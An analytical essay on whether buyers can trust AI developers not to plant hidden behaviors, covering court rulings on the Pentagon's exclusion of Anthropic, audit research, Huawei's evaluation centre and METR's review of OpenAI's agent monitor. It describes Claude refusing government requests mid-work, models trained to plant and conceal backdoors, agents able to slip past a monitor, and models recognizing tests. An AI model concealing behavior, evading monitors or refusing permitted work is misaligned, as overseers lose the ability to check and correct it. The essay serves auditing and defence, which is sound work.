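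Lin's findings don't establish that Anthropic would never put a hidden restriction in Claude. Much of the technical account came from Anthropic's own executives, and Lin could treat it as undisputed because the government offered nothing to contradict it. She was also reviewing the reasons the Department had given, and its fear could be correct even if its officials failed to support it.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Department

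The D.C. Circuit held that the Department had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude presented a risk covered by section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Rao joined. Katsas began with the fact that Anthropic admits it trains Claude not to do certain things. These restrictions had blocked requests from government users more than once. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation, which left the Department unsure that the model would perform "as needed and intended".

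The majority concluded from these facts that the Department had reasonably feared Anthropic would manipulate Claude's design. It didn't require evidence of a bad motive. It also didn't think Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models removed the danger, because the company can influence Claude again with each new version.

The majority's description of Claude's training helps explain its concern. Anthropic disables some specific abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, but it also trains Claude to follow broad principles. Katsas quoted Amodei, who described this as giving Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". A customer can plan around a list of prohibited tasks, but it is much harder to predict how a model with general values will respond to a lawful but unpleasant order that nobody thought to test. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government,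 Katsas had said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work".

That concern covers openly trained refusals as well as hidden ones. If Anthropic trained Claude to refuse to select targets and announced this on its website, the model could still refuse during an operation, and the majority's reasoning would still apply. Katsas also said at the hearing that there was no doubt Anthropic was a "good corporate citizen", according to Courthouse News. Someone can think well of the company, as Katsas apparently did, and still think its values make its product unreliable for war.

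The majority could uphold the exclusion without deciding whether Anthropic was likely to build in hidden behavior, so the ruling is not a finding that open restrictions predict secret ones.

Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, had also accepted that a company may criticize the government or refuse to do business with it, but objected to the "operational uncertainty" that results when an essential AI supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

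Dunbar argued that the Department could address the worry about future models by choosing which models to buy, without blacklisting the company. How convincing this is depends on how hard Claude would be to replace. An agency can easily turn down one new version, but when models improve every few months, it would soon be using an outdated one if it kept declining them. But Hegseth had said that the Department had many other vendors to choose from.

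The majority's reading could also cover many suppliers, since every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. CCIA, a technology industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, calls the precedent "troubling" and warns of uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words indicate that it had different threats in mind.

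The government must still find in writing that an exclusion is necessary, which limits it somewhat. But a court that defers heavily to officials will seldom reject such a finding.

### Henderson's dissent

According to Bot Mutiny, Judge Henderson thought section 4713 didn't authorize the exclusion, because the section doesn't apply to suppliers that are "honest and upfront" about their restrictions. This was enough to decide the case, so she didn't consider whether the Department had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

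Henderson objected in her dissent that a restriction the supplier has disclosed is a matter for ordinary purchasing decisions. An agency that dislikes the restriction can buy something else without treating the supplier like a saboteur. She could have accepted everything the majority wrote about Claude's refusals and still dissented on this ground.

Her interpretation would give suppliers a reason to disclose their restrictions, because disclosure would protect them from this kind of exclusion. The majority's interpretation offers no such protection, so a developer that expects the government to punish an open refusal might say less about what it trains its models to do. Customers would then be less informed, though the ruling doesn't legally protect developers that hide their restrictions either.

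The dissent's reasoning is less helpful to a customer whose main worry is reliability, because a model that refuses in the middle of an operation causes the same trouble whether or not its maker warned the Department that it might. Advance notice helps only if the customer has time to find a replacement.

### Where the rulings conflict

The two rulings on the statutes can both stand. Lin decided whether Anthropic was an "adversary" that might "subvert" a system, while the D.C. Circuit decided whether "any person" might "manipulate" a product. Lin also reviewed Trump's order to all federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on business with contractors, neither of which was before the appeals court.

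The courts also differed in how much they deferred to the Department. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Department obtains AI "during an active military conflict". In the same order, covered in the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges also asked whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. In September the majority treated balancing the risks of a new technology as the Secretary's job. Lin agreed that national security decisions deserve deference, but she thought the Department had to have some articulable reason for suspicion before a court could defer to it.

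Some facts counted for Anthropic in one court and against it in the other. Lin treated Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a routine problem, and nothing in the record suggested that the agency thought Anthropic had acted maliciously. To a court concerned with reliability, such refusals showed that Anthropic's restrictions can stop government work. Both descriptions are accurate, but only Lin's is relevant to whether Anthropic would deceive a customer.

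The courts disagreed about why the Department had acted. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive. The D.C. Circuit majority could find "no causal connection" between the company's advocacy and its exclusion, and thought the Department had acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term.

Both judges relied on the order of events. In the passage reproduced by Reason, Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had advocated limits on AI since its founding without suffering for it. Amodei had published a long article on AI weapons in January 2026, and the Department had kept negotiating. Lin noted that the two bans had also been in place for two years without provoking punishment, and that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement of February 26.

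That statement both criticized the government's position and refused its final offer, so we can't tell from the timing which of the two led to the exclusion. The officials' writings from the time are more informative, but they support both explanations. Hegseth's post demanded access to Claude for every lawful purpose and also attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's memo listed both the contract terms and the company's conduct in the press among the reasons the risk had grown.

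The courts also disagreed about due process. The majority thought the Department had given Anthropic prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion afterwards. Lin found no emergency that justified acting before the company could respond. She thought hearing from Anthropic first would have mattered, because it could easily have corrected the mistaken belief that it had access to deployed models.

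The D.C. Circuit's decision should count for very little when an auditor estimates Anthropic's willingness to build in hidden behavior. The majority would probably have ruled the same way whether Anthropic was scrupulously honest or secretly planning to restrict Claude, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. Lin's decision is somewhat more informative because the government had audited Anthropic's technology and had every reason to show the court any sign of tampering, but produced none. This is mild evidence in Anthropic's favor, and it would be stronger if outsiders knew how thorough the audit had been.

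### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, 2026, Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority's rule gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive". It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the decision conflicts with Lin's.

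Morse writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court will probably take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive branch. The court hadn't announced a decision when Morse wrote on November 20, so the exclusion under section 4713 remained in force.

The government had also appealed Lin's earlier preliminary order to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the full D.C. Circuit rehears the case, it could decide it on the meaning of "manipulate" or on the missing notice, without having to say how likely Anthropic is to alter Claude in secret.

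## Can testing the model replace judging its maker?

Judge Lin thought the Department of War could protect itself by testing each new version of Claude and declining any version it didn't trust. If tests reliably found hidden behavior, buyers could do this with every developer and would have little reason to guess at a developer's character. Current tests aren't that reliable. In the most useful published trial, the best automated method identified the planted behavior 58 percent of the time, and it did much worse on the models that were hardest to audit.

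### How often auditors find a planted behavior

To measure how well an audit works, researchers need models with hidden behaviors they already know about. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, using 14 hidden behaviors. Some are harmless oddities, such as growing peppier as a conversation goes on, while others are closer to what buyers fear, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

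The researchers planted each behavior by training some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them to hide the behavior in two ways. The milder method used only examples of good concealment, and the stronger one also used confessions as examples of what to avoid.

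The auditor was an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write system prompts, chat with the target model and, in most runs, use one extra tool. After writing about 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it had to give ten guesses about the hidden behavior. A run succeeded if another AI model judged any of them correct. The agent made 16 runs on each target model with each tool.

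| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's internals toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus reports from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus many answers with a forced opening | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many continuations of raw text | 58.0% |

The three best tools get around the habits a model learns as an assistant. They make the model start its answer with chosen words, write the user's next message, or continue a text with no chat format. All three used a helper model to supply many varied inputs. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques did no better than chat, partly because the agent often didn't use them.

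Tools that read or alter the model's internals were less useful. On the easiest models they raised the success rate from 40 to 47 percent on average, but they slightly lowered it on models with the stronger secrecy training. Steering models toward honesty made them report faults they didn't have, and the agent spent time on these false leads.

How the researchers trained a model mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on models that learned from documents and received the milder secrecy training. On models that learned from conversations and received the stronger secrecy training, it succeeded 22.2 percent of the time, and no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group a real developer's hidden behavior would resemble.

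A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 would probably do better. But the test conditions were easy, since the agent was told there was something to find and was allowed ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues add that a behavior planted through brief, narrow training may leave clearer traces than one that develops more diffusely. Because every model had a planted behavior, the test didn't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

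In other research, black-box tests have largely failed to detect narrow secret loyalties, and *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* concludes that auditors will probably also need to examine training data and the model's internals.

### Searching without knowing the trigger

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, describe a search that doesn't start from a guess about the behavior. It requires the suspect model's weights, because it compares activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. The auditor proceeds as follows:

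1. Choose a public model that is presumably clean, called the anchor.
2. Run roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect and record its activations at each layer.
3. Train the anchor until its activations on those prompts closely match the suspect's. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal behavior without the hidden part.
4. Run a different set of prompts through both models and score each prompt by how much the models still differ:

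   score = sum over all layers of the distance between the two models' activations

5. Read the highest-scoring prompts for clues about the trigger.

Prompts that merely resemble the trigger also tend to score highly. Haselhorst and colleagues trained one model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter didn't set off the backdoor, but they ranked first among 518 groups of test prompts. When the researchers tried to hide this backdoor from the detector, the backdoor responded to fewer than half of its triggers. They tried this with only one backdoor, so other kinds may be easier to hide.

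They also tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, using the version from before post-training as the anchor. Politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first of the 518 groups. The same procedure on a pair of Llama 2 models scored those topics below average, so post-training doesn't always produce this result. The topics ranked only in the top 5 percent on a DeepSeek model of similar size.

Qwen's censorship is a useful test of the detector because it is already well known. A detector that missed it would be hard to trust with anything subtler, and this one found it without any instruction to look for censorship. The researchers had specified a few of the 518 groups by hand to be close to known triggers, which slightly weakens the test. The signal was also much weaker for censorship than for the planted backdoors.

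Haselhorst and colleagues write in one passage that the result gives "high confidence" that someone installed the behavior deliberately, but in another that their comparison can't establish intent. The second statement is more accurate, because the method picks up any unusual effect of post-training, whether or not anyone planned it.

Finding the censorship also doesn't rule out other hidden behavior in Qwen. The method can rank only the prompts an auditor gives it, and if an arbitrary password triggers a behavior, no related topic would lead the auditor to that password. The anchor was Alibaba's earlier model, so a behavior present in both versions could cancel out. An auditor could use another company's model as the anchor, but the signal was much weaker when the researchers tried this on two of their backdoors. They tested only small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

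### Drawing out what a model withholds

Models with artificially planted secrets may be poor substitutes for real ones, so Casademunt and colleagues used censored Chinese models to test ways of making a model tell the truth. They wrote 90 questions on 12 subjects, such as Falun Gong and the Great Leap Forward, and used an uncensored model to compile more than 1,500 facts that good answers should contain. They then asked each of two Qwen3 models every question ten times.

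Across its ten answers, the smaller model correctly gave 26 percent of the facts. After the researchers trained it on general examples of honesty, it gave 73 percent. Those examples had nothing to do with the censored subjects, so the model must already have contained the extra facts. Starting the conversation with 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions was simpler and also worked well on much larger models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax, although no method removed every false answer.

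The models were also good at detecting their own falsehoods. When the researchers asked a model to judge the accuracy of its own answer, presented as another model's work, it did almost as well as an uncensored model.

These results are encouraging, but finding censored facts is easier than finding a secret loyalty. The auditors knew which subjects to ask about and could check the answers against the historical record. Someone looking for a secret loyalty may not know whom it serves or when it operates. A developer would also have much more reason to make a secret loyalty hard for auditors to uncover than to do the same for censorship meant to satisfy a regulator.

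### What more access adds

| Access | What an auditor can check | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Interface only | Answers to the auditor's prompts | Behavior those prompts don't set off, or that the developer adds later |
| Published weights | Also activations, raw text continuations and differences from other models | Triggers unlike any tested prompt |
| Training data and logs | Also what the developer taught the model, and who changed it | Anything missing from the records |

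Access to a model's weights helps even an auditor who never looks inside the model, because it gives them control over the exact text the model receives. The best AuditBench tools need that control, and an ordinary chat service doesn't have to allow it.

Only the training data and logs are likely to show whether someone intended a behavior. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-evident logs and auditable records of where training data came from. But the developer usually keeps these records, so an auditor must either trust that they are complete or find a way to check them against the finished model.

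### Ten years of testing Huawei

Britain faced a similar problem with Huawei's telecoms equipment. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) near Oxford to examine products used in British networks. Huawei owned the centre, but its permanent staff needed the same clearance as intelligence officers and could read Huawei's source code. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, had the final say over which products the staff examined.

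The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) concluded that the arrangement had sufficiently mitigated any risks to national security, but a year later the board gave only "limited assurance".

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) explains why. In 2018 the centre completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British phone companies. Many were basic mistakes, such as default passwords, and some were left over from earlier versions. The National Cyber Security Centre blamed poor engineering and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

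The centre also couldn't confirm that the source code it had read was the code running in British networks, because Huawei's process for turning source code into finished software was too disorderly to repeat reliably. Even if the centre's engineers had read every line and found no backdoor, the installed software might still have contained one.

Huawei later improved some of this. In 2020 it supplied eight product builds that the centre could link to their source code, and it fixed all the vulnerabilities the centre reported, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021). But the board saw no overall improvement in Huawei's engineering quality that year.

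The centre found many flaws and no sign of state sabotage, but it couldn't rule sabotage out. A deliberate flaw could have looked like one of the several hundred accidental ones. The designers of Crypto AG's rigged machines had intended their flaws to look accidental. The Chinese government could also have exploited an accidental flaw without planting anything.

In July 2020, Britain announced that it would remove Huawei from its 5G networks by 2027. After new American sanctions, officials doubted that the centre testing Huawei's products could give enough assurance about some future ones. Ten years of testing with privileged access couldn't protect Britain from a change in Huawei's circumstances.

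AI models are easier to check in one way, because a buyer can confirm that a downloaded file is identical to the one an auditor tested. But nobody can read a model's weights the way an engineer reads source code. The Huawei centre, with about 40 staff, aimed to examine each relevant product every two years, but developers now replace their AI models much more often.

### What government tests of Chinese models look for

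The US government's main tester of AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, CAISI found that the DeepSeek models were far easier for outsiders to hijack or persuade to ignore their safeguards, and that they repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models.

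CAISI also measured censorship in Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI reported that the model agreed with about 26 percent of the Party's talking points when tested in Chinese but only 7 percent in English. Testing only in English would have missed most of this agreement.

The 2026 evaluations with published details concentrated on capability. Digital Today reported that CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint project of CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, focused on what that model could do in cyberattacks and defense.

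None of these published accounts describes a search for planted behavior. The hijacking tests come closest, but they measure whether an outsider can turn the model against its user, not whether its maker already has. Good scores are therefore almost no evidence that a model has no backdoors, and bad scores are weak evidence that it does, since careless security training would also produce them.

CAISI's sponsors also have an interest in the outcome. In a NIST announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the 2025 results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". That interest is a reason to check the comparisons independently, though it doesn't make them wrong.

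The House Homeland Security Committee (November 2026) warned in a joint report that Chinese models can "differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", and compared their spread to Huawei's. The warning about evaluations is fair, but ordinary tests have limits for American models too, and those limits aren't evidence that any particular model contains something hidden.

### What a clean result is worth

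Suppose an audit detects hidden behaviors as often as the best AuditBench tool and never flags a model that has none. It would still clear 42 percent of models with a hidden behavior, so the likelihood ratio for a clean result is 0.42. An auditor who started with a 10 percent estimate that a model has a hidden behavior should lower it to about 4.5 percent after a clean result. With the 22.2 percent success rate for the hardest models, the ratio is 0.78 and the estimate falls only to about 8 percent. False alarms would bring both ratios closer to 1.

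Repeating the audit helps less than you might expect from these numbers, because a second run with the same tools tends to miss the same things. Using a different method, or the same method with more access, usually reveals more.

Clean test results are even less informative when a model can recognize that it is being tested. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that the research group Neo Research found this ability had risen in Chinese models from almost nothing to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a test scenario was probably fictional. This doesn't suggest that anyone planted hidden behavior in the model, but a model that can tell when it is being tested could behave differently afterwards.

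An auditor can combine a test result with evidence about the developer by multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio for each, but the ratio for the test result depends on who the developer is. A skilled company trying to hide something could train its model against the tests it expected, as AuditBench did when it trained its models not to confess. A clean result should reassure an auditor less if the developer has deceived its users before. It is more reassuring about behavior that an outsider might have planted or that might have arisen by accident, because nobody at the company would have been preparing the model for the audit.

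A test that finds hidden behavior can be much stronger evidence than one that finds none. If several independent teams can make a model sabotage code with the same trigger, the developer's good reputation is no reason to keep using the model. Reputation still matters in judging who was responsible, since the insecure code CrowdStrike found in R1 may have been an accident.

Testing can also make a developer less willing to plant hidden behavior. A company that expects auditors to catch such behavior has more reason to refuse, even if the tests would have missed it.

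A buyer who remains unsure can limit what the model can do, an approach Banerjee and Aarne call AI control. Because nobody may ever be certain that a model has no hidden behavior, the buyer monitors it in use and blocks harmful actions. For example, a company could let Qwen draft code but have people and other tools check it before it runs. These precautions can fail too, but they don't require the company to know what Alibaba would agree to do in secret.

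## How an auditor should weigh words against conduct

An auditor weighs a developer's *stated policy* (what it says it will do) against its *demonstrated policy* (what its record shows it does). Financial auditors have long had to do the same, because they check accounts written by managers who benefit when the accounts look good. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which many countries have adopted or adapted.

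### What financial auditors don't take on trust

Under ISA 500, the IAASB's standard on audit evidence, evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from an independent source outside the company or if the auditor obtains it directly. A bank's confirmation of a balance is therefore better evidence than the finance director's word. Auditors question managers too, but inquiry alone "ordinarily does not provide sufficient audit evidence" that nothing is materially wrong, in the wording reproduced by TaxGuru. The British version, published by the Financial Reporting Council (2020), lists inquiry alongside six other procedures, including reperformance, in which the auditor repeats the company's own work.

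ISA 580 covers written representations, the letters in which managers confirm facts and accept responsibility for the accounts. The IAASB began revising the standard in 2004, partly over concerns that auditors relied too heavily on these letters, according to its *Basis for Conclusions*, and approved the new version in December 2007. Auditors must still obtain the letters, but XRB's *ISA (NZ) 580*, the New Zealand version, says they do not provide enough evidence "on their own about any of the matters with which they deal". If managers won't confirm that they have met their basic responsibilities, British and Irish auditors must decline to give an opinion on the accounts, according to Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*.

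ISA 240, the auditing standard on fraud, requires auditors to stay skeptical and to assume that managers at any company could override its controls. Auditors therefore test unusual accounting entries even at companies with excellent reputations. A revised version of the standard applies to financial years that begin on or after December 15, 2026.

These rules carry over to AI developers fairly well. Asking a company whether it has planted a backdoor is an inquiry, and honest and dishonest companies will both answer no. A signed letter is somewhat better because it makes a named person responsible for the answer, but the signer has to be in a position to know. Most of Crypto AG's staff didn't know about the backdoors in its machines and could have signed such a letter in good faith.

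The fraud rule is probably the most useful of the three. A chief executive who wants a secretly loyal model can override the company's controls, so an auditor should sample late additions to the training data and unexplained prompt changes at every developer, even those with good reputations.

Outside evidence is harder to get. A cloud provider could confirm how much computing power a developer rented, which might expose an undisclosed training run. But no outsider holds a second copy of the training data the way a bank holds its own record of a company's balance. An AI auditor therefore depends much more on the company's own files than a financial auditor does.

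### How cheaply a developer could fake each kind of evidence

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence argued that an employer can learn something about a job applicant from a qualification only if weaker applicants would find it harder to obtain. The same reasoning applies to a developer's assurances. If a dishonest company could give an assurance as easily as an honest company, the assurance should barely change an auditor's estimate of whether the developer is honest.

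The table runs roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | How cheaply could a dishonest developer fake it? |
|---|---|
| Published principles | Very cheaply, by writing a page of text |
| Released prompts and training specifications | Cheaply, by publishing one prompt and running another |
| Contract terms | Cheap to sign, but expensive to break if the customer finds out |
| Observed model behavior | Hard on subjects the auditor tests, easy if the trigger is unknown |
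| Access given to outsiders | Fairly easily if the company chooses what they see, much less easily if they choose |
| Costly past choices | Only by bearing the cost |
| Records of concealment | Nobody fakes a bad record, but a clean one may mean only that nobody has caught the company |

A law against false statements can make published principles more informative. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about their compliance with their own safety frameworks. It probably doesn't cover a false assurance that a model has no political slant. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing the law will matter for AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

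Outsiders can sometimes check a released prompt. Grok showed users its instruction about Musk and Trump when they asked, so anyone could have compared that text with a published version. A training specification is harder to check because it describes what the developer wanted, and the model may have learned something else.

When a company gives up money to uphold a principle, its choice is good evidence only of its commitment to that principle. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, for example, is weak evidence of whether it would hide something that served its own purposes. The refusal may also have won the company some customers and recruits, so Anthropic probably lost less overall than the contract was worth.

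### The gap between word and deed

In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight voluntary commitments the companies made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

The scores depend on what companies disclosed, so a company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it could still get zero. An auditor can conclude from the scores that many companies gave the public no way to check their promises, but not that they broke them.

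Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues tested models against their developers' published specifications in the same year. Their program turned more than 100 statements about how models should behave into test prompts, gave them to 16 models from six developers, and used the developers' own models to judge the answers. They found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent, though developers have since replaced most of these models. An honest developer can easily fail to train a model exactly as it intended, so scattered failures are weak evidence of willingness to build in hidden behavior. Departures that consistently favored one government or company would deserve more attention.

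In a more detailed case, one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research worked inside OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026, to stress-test the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the two had access to the codebase, the monitor's prompts and internal documents, and that they interviewed about a dozen staff.

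*Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that evaluators estimated between 75 and 94 percent of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring. The figure for the company's internal coding agents was 99.2 percent. When the review began, the monitor didn't cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. One flaw left about a tenth of the eligible coding traffic unmonitored from May to July, though OpenAI's staff had spotted it before the evaluators arrived. The evaluators also found several ways an agent could have avoided the monitor.

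OpenAI could truthfully have said throughout this period that it monitored its internal agents. A reader might have taken that to mean all of them, all the time. An auditor should therefore ask both whether a control exists and what share of the activity it covers.

The flaws are very weak evidence of whether OpenAI would plant a hidden behavior, since an honest company with a new and complicated system would probably have similar ones. The monitor is also meant to catch models that act against OpenAI's intentions, so even a perfect version might miss a behavior that OpenAI intended.

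Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but that METR hadn't evaluated the claim. A week later, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a system with several layers that now covers every reinforcement learning run for its most capable models. This coverage would close the largest gap, but it remains a stated policy until an outsider checks it.

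METR had carried out a similar exercise at Anthropic earlier in the year and reported several new vulnerabilities in a subset of the company's monitoring and security systems (METR, 2026). Anthropic had patched some of them, and none severely undermined the major claims in its published report on sabotage risk. The two exercises covered different systems, so they don't show which company is more careful.

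### What access to outsiders is worth

Both companies let outsiders look for embarrassing faults and publish the results. This counts somewhat in their favor, but how much depends on the terms. For example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR didn't change any conclusions during the company's review.

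METR had much more access for a later study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers, which is a reasonable motive. METR could disclose that the redactions had happened and freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Deeper access gave METR better evidence but left readers more dependent on METR's judgment.

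The evaluators' independence therefore matters a lot. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access, and said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the companies they assess. A month earlier, SE Gyges had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that this wouldn't be enough. Anthropic can withdraw the access at any time, and METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

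The objection is fair, and financial auditors with such ties might have to step aside. But METR's findings still have value. METR published unwelcome results about OpenAI, and outsiders would learn something if a developer suddenly ended an evaluator's access. Because of such ties, though, a favorable conclusion from a friendly evaluator should move an estimate less than an unfavorable one.

### A worked example

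The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose an auditor initially sees a 5 percent chance that a developer is willing to plant a hidden behavior for its government, then learns that the developer's model refuses a subject that the law requires it to refuse. If 95 percent of willing developers and 90 percent of unwilling ones would have a model that refuses this subject, Bayes' rule raises the estimate only to about 5.3 percent.

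Suppose instead the auditor finds that the company voluntarily goes further than the law requires, for example by restricting subjects and countries the law doesn't cover. If 50 percent of willing companies and 10 percent of unwilling ones do this, the likelihood ratio is 5. The estimate that the company is willing then rises from 5 percent to about 21 percent. That is a large change, but the company would still probably refuse.

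Over-compliance is much stronger evidence when an auditor can establish that it was voluntary. Crude filters and reused weights can make a company look over-compliant when nobody chose the extra restrictions. If such accidents affect 30 percent of all companies, the pattern will appear in 65 percent of willing companies and 37 percent of unwilling ones. The likelihood ratio then drops to about 1.8, and the estimate rises only to about 8.5 percent.

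An auditor can also easily count the same evidence more than once. Suppose the auditor finds the extra restrictions in the developer's chatbot, in the version it sells to businesses and in the weights it publishes. If all three products use the same weights, finding the restrictions in one makes it nearly certain that they will appear in the others. The first finding multiplies the odds by 5, which raises the estimate from 5 percent to about 21 percent. The other two have a ratio of about 1, so they should barely change it. Multiplying by 5 all three times would wrongly raise the estimate to 87 percent.

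In general, the auditor has to ask how surprising the new evidence is after the earlier evidence:

ratio for the second finding = P(second finding if willing, given the first) ÷ P(second finding if unwilling, given the first)

Suppose the developer trained a separate model for foreign customers, and that model also over-complies. Among companies that over-comply at home, perhaps 90 percent of those willing to build in hidden behavior and 75 percent of those unwilling would also over-comply abroad. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, which raises the estimated probability that the developer is willing from 21 to about 24 percent.

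An auditor should count reports that share a source as one piece of evidence. Most of the articles and political statements about R1's insecure code for Tibetan customers rely on one set of tests by CrowdStrike. If a developer's principles, blog posts and interviews with its chief executive all repeat one message from the same communications team, they should also count once.

### When legal exposure outweighs character

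Willingness is only part of the risk, because a company that would prefer to refuse may still give in to legal pressure. Let *w* be the chance that the developer is willing, and *c* the chance that an unwilling developer gives in. If willing developers always agree when asked, then:

P(agrees if asked) = w + (1 − w) × c

Without legal pressure, the developer in the example has a 5 percent chance of agreeing if it has shown no over-compliance, and a 21 percent chance if it has. But if legal pressure would make 17 percent of unwilling companies give in, a developer with no over-compliance also has a 21 percent chance of agreeing. If more than 17 percent would give in, legal exposure matters more than the difference in character.

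States with strong powers may also ask more often. The next table uses assumed rates. A state with little power over the developer makes a secret request 5 percent of the time and never forces an unwilling company to agree. A state with strong powers asks 30 percent of the time, and 60 percent of unwilling companies give in. The chance of succeeding unnoticed is 50 percent in both cases.

| Developer | Asked | Agrees if asked | Overall chance of undetected hidden behavior |
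|---|---|---|---|
| No over-compliance, weak state power | 5% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Over-compliance, weak state power | 5% | 21% | 0.5% |
| No over-compliance, strong state power | 30% | 62% | 9.3% |
| Over-compliance, strong state power | 30% | 68% | 10.3% |

Over-compliance roughly quadruples the risk where the state is weak, but raises it by only about a tenth where the state is strong. An auditor who spends weeks interpreting the refusals of a company in a strong state will therefore learn very little about the overall risk.

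The result depends heavily on the 60 percent figure. If a state's powers don't cover the change that worries a buyer, as Huawei's lawyers argued about China, *c* may be much lower and character becomes important again.

Of these quantities, the auditor can most directly reduce the chance that a hidden behavior goes unnoticed. The best AuditBench tool had a success rate of 58 percent. An extra test that caught the same share of the hidden behaviors that would otherwise have escaped would reduce the 9.3 percent figure to about 3.9 percent.

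### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an AI audit can support.

| Level | Typical length | Access | Chance of catching deliberate concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Interface access to several versions, some internal information | The audit can't detect it |
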